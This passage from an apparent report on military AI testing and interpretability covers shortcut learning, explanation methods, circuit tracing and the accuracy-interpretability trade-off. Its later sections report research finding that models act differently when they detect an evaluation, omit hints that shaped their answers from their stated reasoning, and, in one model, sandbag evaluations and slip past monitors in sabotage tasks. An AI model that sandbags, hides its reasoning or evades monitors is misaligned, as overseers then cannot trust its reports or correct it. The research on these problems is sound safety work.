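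This is good evidence that the network exploited differences between hospitals, though it does not show that those differences explain the whole drop. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.815 is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at a single institution did about as well on the Indiana data as on their own institution's data, but worse on each other's. The researchers also say that they could not fully assess what else differed between the hospitals.

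The third case differs from the others because the misleading pattern was true. In the 1990s a project in Pittsburgh tried to work out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. One of its papers, *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support*, lists logistic regression (a weighted sum squeezed into a probability, like the simplest vehicle classifier), neural networks and rule-based systems among the methods the project was comparing. According to Caruana's (2017) lecture slides, *Transparent ML*, neural networks were the most accurate, but the rule-based system, which people could read, had learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

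The rule matched the records. Doctors regarded asthmatics with pneumonia as being at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. If a hospital had sent them home because of the rule, they would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. The team considered the neural network too risky and chose logistic regression instead.

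Years later, Caruana and others applied a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature of the patient, and found similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease that the rule-based system had not revealed. In an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers say they believe the old neural network had learned these patterns too. This is plausible, but they do not report checking the old network. They also point out that whether such a pattern is right or wrong depends on how it is used. An insurer could use it to estimate deaths under existing care, but a doctor could not use it to decide whom to admit.

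More test data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma problem, because asthmatics there would have kept receiving intensive care and surviving. Conditions would have changed only when doctors began to act on the model's advice. The same problem could arise with military records. Suppose convoys on a certain road are rarely attacked because they have always had an armed escort, and a planning model learns only that attacks there are rare. If a commander trusts the model and sends the next convoy without an escort, that convoy will face conditions that do not appear in the data.

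Recent work on military AI describes these dangers but does little to measure them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the familiar case of a model that fails in a new landscape, and a less obvious one. In the second case, engineers train a weapon's model on data from many climates but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. They adjust it after each mistake there until it fits the European sites too closely and does worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes. Varied training data may therefore not be enough if the testing is narrow. Both cases are hypothetical, and the paper does not report how far accuracy would fall. The horse and X-ray studies show that the mechanism is real, but not how common it is in weapons.

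### What a successful test can establish

None of this makes testing useless. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials. Its true failure rate $p$ may still be above zero, because a system that fails rarely can get through 3,000 trials by luck. The probability of doing so is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.000998$$

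or just under 0.1 per cent. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect run, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A convenient approximation is that $n$ trials without a failure put the rate below $3/n$. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. One failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

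The calculation requires independent trials, a condition testers can easily fail to meet. If the 3,000 trials are video frames from 30 drone flights, the 100 frames from one flight will show much the same vehicles in the same light. In the extreme case, where the classifier gets all of a flight's frames right or all of them wrong, the testers have only 30 independent trials. The limit on the failure rate per flight is then 9.5 per cent, nearly a hundred times higher than the limit from 3,000 independent trials.

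The result also covers only the conditions from which the testers drew their trials. Suppose 5 per cent of the vehicles that the classifier meets in war appear in conditions that the test left out, and call its failure rate there $r$. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.95\,p + 0.05\,r$$

The test limits $p$ to about 0.1 per cent but gives no limit for $r$, which could be as high as 100 per cent. In the worst case, the overall rate is about 5.1 per cent, roughly 50 times the rate suggested by the test. More trials of the same kind would lower the limit on $p$ but would still give no limit for $r$.

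### Whether wider testing would be enough

One reply is that testers should include the missing conditions, for example by photographing civilian traffic in forests if the classifier fails there. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) accepts that nobody can test a neural network exhaustively and calls for extensive validation across many scenarios, including rare ones and deliberate attacks.

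Wider testing would catch many shortcuts. In the invented test of 1,000 photographs, the background model got all 50 pictures with an unusual background wrong, so scoring those pictures separately would have been enough to expose it. Zech and colleagues largely removed the hospital shortcut by balancing their training data, without having to follow the network's calculations.

But in both cases somebody first had to suspect the background or the hospital. The people who used the horse pictures did not suspect the source tags, and the researchers who discovered the tags at first overlooked the blue borders. Testers can split their results by season, camera or type of road only if they think to.

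Testers also cannot try every combination of the conditions they do think of. Ten conditions with two possible values each, such as day or night and snow or no snow, have 1,024 combinations. Running 3,000 trials of each would take about three million trials, and with 20 conditions the total would exceed three billion. Computer simulation makes trials cheaper, but the ICRC doubts that it can make up for the tests that cannot be run. To build an accurate simulation, developers must know all the critical scenarios and how to recreate them, and even for simple tasks simulations generally cannot replicate the real world. Mathematical proof can cover every input, but only within a range that someone has specified.

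Engineers can test far fewer combinations of conditions if they know that most of the conditions don't affect the model's output. Knowing this means knowing what the model responds to, which is part of what people mean by its reasons. So testing and understanding are less separate than the objection assumes. Some of the best evidence about a model's reasons comes from tests that change one thing at a time, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues added a source tag to an image of a Ferrari.

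The argument from untested conditions supports finding out what a model responds to, by any method that works. On its own, it does not show that every military model must be simple enough to read, or that the soldier using it, and not only the engineer, needs the explanation. The argument is also weaker where conditions are few and stable. If a classifier is used only on one stretch of open water, and testers have sampled that water in all seasons, knowing the classifier's reasons adds less to what they already know.

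The case for demanding intelligible reasons is strongest where an enemy can change the conditions after testing. An enemy who worked out that the background model relied on trees to identify tanks would park its tanks in open fields. The model would label them civilian, and the army's engineers could have predicted this only if they had also known that the model relied on trees.

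## Methods that explain a black box, and how far they can be believed

The army's engineers would have needed a separate explanation method to find out that the background model responded to trees. DARPA began funding research on such methods in May 2017. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency wanted users to understand a system's rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and how it would behave in future.

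An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong. Suppose a classifier responds to the mud under a tank's tracks, but a heatmap highlights the turret. An officer would find the heatmap plausible, but it would lack faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. A faithful heatmap would highlight the mud, even though that would look odd. Because nobody knows beforehand what the classifier responded to, researchers cannot check a heatmap against the right answer. They usually test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input or the network and observing whether the explanation changes as it should.

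### Heatmaps from gradients

Researchers also call heatmaps saliency maps. To make the simplest kind, software applies the calculus used in training, but it keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how the score $S$ would change with each pixel:

$$E_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

A large value means that slightly brightening pixel $i$ would change the score a lot. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that for a linear model this calculation returns the weights. So if $S$ is the weighted total $z$ of the simplest vehicle classifier, every photograph gets the same map. In a neural network the gradient also depends on the photograph, so a tank and a bus get different maps.

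The gradient describes only tiny changes, and this can hide a feature that matters. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of one pixel until the pixel is half bright, where the score reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 if the pixel were black. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by starting from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually all black, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real photograph:

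$$E_i = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the pixel gets a value of 1, the whole rise in the score. But a pixel that matches the baseline always gets a value of zero. With a black baseline, this includes any black pixels in the shadow under a tank's hull, even if the network responds to that shadow.

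Other methods are meant to make the maps easier to read. *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to many copies of a photograph and averages their maps. *Grad-CAM* uses the last layer of the network that still keeps track of position, and produces a coarse patch of colour over the regions that raised the score. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, which gives crisp pictures in which the object is easy to recognise.

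### A simple model fitted around one photograph

An army may lack the weights needed to calculate gradients, for example because a contractor supplied the classifier as a sealed product. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and others published in 2016, needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Gunning and Aha classify LIME as "model induction", which means experimenting on a black box to infer a simpler model that behaves approximately like it.

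For the vehicle classifier, LIME would work as follows:

1. Software divides the photograph into, say, 50 patches.
2. It makes 1,000 copies and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. The classifier scores every copy.
4. The software fits a weighted sum to these scores, with one weight per patch, and counts the copies that most resemble the original more heavily.
5. It highlights the patches with the largest weights.

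If $f(c)$ is the classifier's score for copy $c$, $g(c)$ is the score from the fitted sum, and $\pi(c)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, the fit minimises

$$\sum_c \pi(c)\,\bigl(f(c)-g(c)\bigr)^2$$

A person can read the 50 weights, but they describe how the classifier behaves only on images close to this photograph, and may be useless for the next vehicle. A second run with different random copies can give somewhat different weights. A tank with grey squares over it is also unlike anything in the training data, so LIME partly measures how the classifier reacts to grey squares.

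### Dividing a score among features

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the features are the members, and the winnings are the difference they make to the score. The method adds features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score when it joins. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the value of feature $i$ is

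$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose a version of the vehicle classifier uses a thermal camera and responds to two features, a hot engine and a tank-like shape. Its score is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with heat alone, 0.3 with shape alone and 0.9 with both. With two features there are only two orders, so each counts for half:

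$$\phi_{\text{heat}}=\tfrac12(0.5-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.3)=0.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{shape}}=\tfrac12(0.3-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)=0.3$$

The two values add up to the full rise of 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9. This always holds for Shapley values and is one reason they are popular. Both methods' results are calculated correctly from the same four scores, but LIME's weights need not add up to the full rise. If its fit counts a copy half as much for each missing feature, LIME gives heat 0.53 and shape 0.33, a total of about 0.87.

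A Shapley value is easy to misread. If the crew hid the tank's outline, the score would fall by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5, but an officer who sees "shape: 0.3" might expect it to fall by 0.3. The figures differ because heat and shape together raise the score by 0.2 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the method splits this extra amount equally between them. The officer can't tell from the two values that the classifier responds to the combination.

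Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of features. Two features have four combinations, but 20 patches of a photograph have 1,048,576, so software usually estimates the values from a random sample of combinations. The software must also fill in any features left out of a combination, and the choice of replacement can change the values.

### The smallest change that alters the label

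A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest possible, that would have changed the output. Suppose the thermal classifier labels a vehicle military if its score is above 0.4. For the tank with a score of 0.9, the counterfactual is "with a cold engine, the label would have been civilian", because the score would have been 0.3. Hiding the shape would not have been enough. If the threshold were 0.6, either change would have been enough, and the software would have to select one to show.

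Anyone can verify a counterfactual by making the change and running the classifier again, an advantage heatmaps lack. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar when they cut the source tag out of the horse pictures. But one counterfactual shows only one way to change the label, and the classifier may respond to other features too.

The smallest change to a photograph that alters its classification may mean nothing to a person. Suppose each of the 10,000 weights in the simplest vehicle classifier is either 0.02 or −0.02, and a photograph has a total $z$ of 2, which gives a score of 0.88. Changing every pixel by 1 per cent of the brightness range, in the direction that lowers $z$, brings $z$ to 0 and the score to 0.5, but nobody would see the difference. Useful counterfactuals therefore need features that people recognise, such as heat, speed or length.

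### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

In 2018, when saliency maps were already popular, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot have been showing it. They randomised Inception v3, a network trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs, in 17 stages. They also tested smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

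Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers scrambled the network, as they should. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not change, however much of the network was scrambled. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost at once. Someone who only looked at the map could have missed the difference.

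For the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although the network had not learned what a zero looks like.

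Adebayo and colleagues compared the crisp maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network, and the two looked very similar. An officer who sees a tank's outline highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the tank, when the software has only traced its edges.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged part of this result, finding that the outcome of the scrambling test depends on the choice of images. Each image in its tasks contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the correct object to highlight was clear in advance. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed the test on these tasks. The 2018 verdict on particular methods is therefore less certain, but the warning against judging maps by eye still stands.

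Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that coloured pixels according to a random calculation on the weights would pass, because its maps would change completely when the weights were scrambled. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the same two tests to networks that find and label several objects in one picture, which is closer to what a drone's software does. An army would need to run such tests on its own detector, because a method may pass on one network and fail on another. It would also need to check each suspicious map by changing the input.

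People can also manipulate explanations to mislead an auditor. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post hoc explanations are the wrong basis for high-stakes decisions even when everyone is honest.

### Features and circuits inside a network

All the methods described so far relate outputs to inputs. Another line of research, often called mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out what happens in between. The main obstacle is that a single unit in a network rarely represents a single concept. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to networks representing more concepts than they have units, so each unit has to help represent several.

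A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to separate these mixtures. For the vehicle classifier, it could take the outputs $h$ of the 500 hidden units, turn them into 10,000 new numbers $f$, called features, and then rebuild the original 500 from those:

$$f=\max(0,\,W_1h+b_1),\qquad \hat{h}=W_2f+b_2$$

Training adjusts $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

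The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt numbers. The second penalises the use of many features at once, so most features are zero for any given photograph. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the photographs that activate it most strongly. If those photographs all show caterpillar tracks, the name might be "tracks". The name is a guess, and the feature may also respond to something the researchers haven't noticed.

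Finding features does not show how the network uses them, so researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, built *attribution graphs* to trace this. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method's "replacement model", in which more readable components substitute for parts of the original network and imitate their outputs. Lindsey and colleagues built one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given request, software calculates how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, and removes the weak connections. Researchers then group related features by hand.

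The researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change inside the network and then observed it.

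Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the requests they tried, and even then into only a small fraction of what the model did. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, and the graph marks the differences as errors that nobody can interpret. The graphs also didn't explain *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between words in a language model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to cover it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that an audit would very likely miss computations that matter for safety. A military auditor who found nothing wrong in such graphs would therefore have little evidence that the model was safe.

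A newer method is cheaper and reads out words directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. At each layer $\ell$, a language model holds a long list of numbers $h_\ell$ for every fragment of text. The researchers measured how small changes in this list affect the list at the final layer, for the same fragment and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

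$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

The lens multiplies $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's own last step, which turns numbers into words. The result is a ranked list of the words that the model's state at that layer makes it more likely to produce, now or later. In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

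Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these internal words influence what the model reports. They asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. For each item, they split the model's internal representation into a part that the lens can express, which accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the first part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. The lens therefore captures much of what the model can report, but not the more than 90 per cent of variation in its internal activity that lies outside the first part. The lens can also name a concept only if a single fragment of text stands for it, so "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads) shows up as two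 separate words.

The most relevant result for military testing comes from safety evaluations. During some of them, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed these representations, harmful behaviour sometimes appeared that the ordinary evaluation had not revealed. A planning model could similarly do well in an exercise partly because its inputs look like an exercise, and test scores alone would not reveal this.

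### A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is the easiest explanation to obtain. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), it is faithful to the extent that the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Nothing guarantees this match, because the model produces the steps in the same way as any other text. In one of their graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found the model working backwards from an expected answer to make up an intermediate result that would lead to it.

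Suppose a staff officer asks a model for a route and mentions that the colonel prefers the northern bridge. The model recommends the northern bridge and cites load limits and road surfaces in its reasoning, but not the colonel's preference. If it would have chosen the southern bridge without the remark, its stated reasoning omits the factor that changed its recommendation.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers tested whether two reasoning models disclosed what had influenced their answers. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and added hints that pointed to a particular answer, such as the user's own opinion or an answer hidden in the accompanying data. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese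 model, did so in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so detail isn't a sign that an account is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and training type and model family predicted them better than model size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that repeated an answer they had supposedly given earlier, doing so 35.5 per cent of the time. These figures depend partly on how the responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

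Using a keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, an officer who sees only the recommended route would usually not learn that the colonel's remark had influenced it.

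Other evidence favours written reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly better at disclosing such cues than non-reasoning models. Young also cites an argument by Baker and others that a chain of thought can help people catch misbehaviour even if it does not mirror the computation exactly. An overseer may need only a trace of the problem in the text to start investigating.

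Researchers call this weaker property *monitorability*, and it can decline from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card reported a "substantial decrease".

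OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text and reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, it concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety experts fear other companies will copy the design and extend it until people cannot read a model's reasoning steps at all. An army that relies on a model's written reasoning today may therefore lose some of that evidence when it upgrades.

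### Explanations in the field and in the laboratory

Who can use a method depends largely on how long it takes. The table assumes a vehicle classifier that needs 20 milliseconds to score a photograph, and a gradient calculation that takes twice as long again. Hardware that processes many copies at once would shorten these times.

| Method | Access needed | Approximate time for one output |
|---|---|---|
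| Gradient map | Weights | 0.06 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Weights | 3 seconds |
| LIME, 1,000 copies | Inputs and outputs | 20 seconds |
| Exact Shapley values, 10 features | Inputs and outputs | 20 seconds |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 patches | Inputs and outputs | 5.8 hours |

A fielded system could show a gradient map or Grad-CAM heat map beside the model's label almost at once. It could also show Shapley values or a counterfactual that quickly if the model has only a handful of named features. LIME could serve an analyst who has minutes to check a proposed target, but not a ship's crew under missile attack. A language model's chain of thought arrives with its answer, and an operator can use it to find things to check, but not as proof of why the model gave that answer. Only experiments with people can establish whether any of these explanations improve operators' decisions.

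Fast methods must also remain faithful under field conditions. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, warn in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that the explainability of object detectors depends heavily on the network's design, its training data and where it is used, and often degrades when the data shift. They give no figures, but if they are right, a heatmap is least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, where an operator would most want one. Developers would have to repeat the faithfulness tests on data from each new theatre before showing the maps to operators.

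Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are tools for developers and investigators. Someone must first train an extra network, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person then needs one to two hours to understand a single graph, plus time for checks. The Jacobian lens is much faster because it needs only one multiplication per layer once the averages have been computed. In principle, it could run alongside a planning model and alert engineers to suspicious words. However, it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company selling a closed model may refuse to give.

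An investigator looking into a mistaken strike has weeks and can use all of these methods, even the slowest, if the unit kept the records needed to repeat the run.

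## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

An army could avoid doubtful heatmaps by using an interpretable model from the start, because such a model needs no separate explanation method. The usual objection is that interpretable models make more mistakes, which researchers call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The statistician Leo Breiman described a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in 2001. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, as Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. DARPA made the idea famous with its August 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It gave deep learning as an example of methods that are very accurate but hard to explain, and decision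 trees as an example of methods that are easy to explain but less accurate.

A day later, DARPA's slides for bidders, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented this claim as a graph. The vertical axis is prediction accuracy and the horizontal axis is explainability, with deep learning at the top left and decision trees at the lower right. The graph did not come from an experiment. The slides label it "notional", and Gunning and Aha did too when they reprinted it in 2019.

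Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the axes of DARPA's chart of accuracy against interpretability have no units and that no one could tell which algorithms its points represent. Comparing a tree-building program from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would be unfair to trees. DARPA itself did not regard the trade-off as fixed, and wanted researchers to find more explainable models that still performed well. It was also willing to fund interpretable models even if they were less accurate.

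### Defining the cost

Let $A$ be all the models that could perform a task, $I$ the interpretable ones among them, and $L(f)$ the error rate of model $f$ on new cases. The cost of interpretability is the lowest error among the interpretable models minus the lowest error among all models:

$$C=\min_{f\in I}L(f)-\min_{f\in A}L(f)$$

If the best interpretable vehicle classifier is wrong in 8 per cent of cases and the best classifier of any kind is wrong in 5 per cent, $C$ is 3 percentage points. $C$ can be zero or close to zero, but it cannot be negative if both error rates use the same data and the same measure of error, because every interpretable model also belongs to $A$.

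Researchers never know these two minimums. They train a few models and compare them on a limited test set, so the difference they measure can be negative. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights.

The loss of accuracy also depends on which models people count as interpretable, since broadening the set $I$ can reduce the loss but not increase it. Rudin takes Breiman to mean linear models and trees built by CART, a 1984 program that uses rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree overall. She also accepts optimised trees and additive models if they fit on a sheet of paper. In a linear model of reoffending, the risk score must change by the same amount with every year of age. An additive model can let the risk fall through a person's twenties and then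 level off, which is closer to what happens. Breiman and Rudin therefore disagree partly about which models to compare.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin's case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Limited and noisy data usually allow many different models to be about equally accurate.
2. If there are many such models and they are varied, some of them are probably simple enough to interpret.
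3. A post hoc explanation cannot match a black box perfectly.
4. When a decision can do serious harm, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building a good one.
5. So developers should look for an interpretable model first, and use a black box only if no interpretable model is as accurate.

The models in the first premise form what researchers call the Rashomon set. Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If $F$ is the collection of models under consideration, $f^*$ is the most accurate of them and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, then

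$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in F: L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

If the best model errs in 20 per cent of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model with an error of 21 per cent or less. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also defines the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of models in $F$ that belong to this set.

Some simple arithmetic shows why noise helps simple models keep up. Suppose an army wants to predict which lorries will break down next month. If only wear mattered, a complex model would err in 1 per cent of cases and a simple one in 6 per cent. Now suppose that luck, such as a careless driver or a lucky escape, reverses the outcome in a share $\rho$ of cases. A prediction is then wrong if the model was right about the wear and luck reversed the outcome, or if the model was wrong and luck did not:

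$$L'=(1-L)\rho+L(1-\rho)=\rho+(1-2\rho)L$$

With $\rho$ at 30 per cent, the complex model is wrong in 30.4 per cent of cases and the simple one in 32.4 per cent. The gap has shrunk from five points to two, and a test on a few hundred lorries could easily miss it.

Semenova and colleagues also note that complex models trained on noisy data do worse on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model. The restriction leaves a set in which a larger fraction of the models are about equally good.

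The second premise also requires that simple models be able to approximate the complex ones well, a condition Rudin states in her 2025 paper. Noise alone does not guarantee this. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proposes a rough test in which developers run several standard algorithms on the same data. If all of them do about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for an interpretable model is worth the effort.

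Rudin supports the third premise by arguing that an explanation that matched everything the black box computed would be the same function, so people could use it in place of the black box. She adds that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about which information the model uses. For example, journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this may be wrong, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could have produced the same pattern.

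### Her examples

American courts use COMPAS in decisions about bail and parole. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that the learning algorithm CORELS built from records in Broward County, Florida. The CORELS model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two models had similar rates of true and false alarms on the Florida data.

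COMPAS is an awkward example of a black box, though, because experts designed it without a standard learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts do not need a secret formula, but it is weak evidence about large learned models. For those, she cites other research in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

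Rudin's example from credit scoring is a more direct test. In 2018 FICO took part in a competition whose entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team broke the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model, according to *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019). Rudin reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the data. The interpretable entry, an additive model, won FICO's Recognition Prize.

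Rudin reached her view while predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. But power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped her team correct the data and drop false assumptions. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse ones, with few inputs. The formula for $C$ excludes this gain because it holds the data fixed.

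She wrote in her earlier paper that she had never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. The applications she lists are in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, where developers mostly work with tables of noisy data. Her experience is good evidence about predicting lorry breakdowns, which uses similar data, but much weaker evidence about recognising tanks.

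### Measurements on tables of data

Rudin's critics can point to cases in which interpretability reduced accuracy. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters studied software that estimates the cost of making a new product, and found support for an inverse relation between explainability and accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports "a real accuracy cost" for an additive model, which had an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.917 for a black box.

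The same paper also challenges Rudin's third premise. It turned a black box's explanations into a separate predictor and measured how much accuracy was lost. The loss was small on the datasets it tested, so the paper concludes that people can keep the accurate black box and still learn most of what an interpretable model would have shown them. This is a serious reply for a developer who wants a summary of general trends, but it does not fully answer the point about COMPAS, because an explanation can predict outcomes well and still name the wrong cause.

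Most datasets in these comparisons are tables, in which each row is a case and each column a named quantity. INSEAD Knowledge reports an analysis of nearly 100 standard classification datasets, on topics such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. For almost 70 per cent of them, an interpretable model was available with no loss of accuracy, while for the rest, using one meant losing some accuracy.

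In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained three kinds of black box and four kinds of interpretable model on two public datasets. One task was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, and the other was to predict which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least 645,000 dollars. On both, the best black box was right in 89 per cent of cases and the best interpretable model in 88 per cent.

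The result for the houses changed when the researchers compared the models only on the quarter of houses that each ranked highest, which was the share that tax assessors could inspect. The best black box was correct for 85 per cent of these houses and the best interpretable model for 78 per cent. Over 5,403 inspections, the black box would make about 378 more correct choices. In the students' data, the best model of each kind scored 77 per cent. A headquarters that can examine only a quarter of the sites its software flags has the same problem as the assessors, and a comparison of overall accuracy could miss a difference between models on the sites it would examine.

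Bell and colleagues did not include additive models, which might have narrowed the gap. An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is one of the most accurate of these. It computes a score by adding a constant, a separate curve for each feature and, in its fuller form, a surface for some pairs of features:

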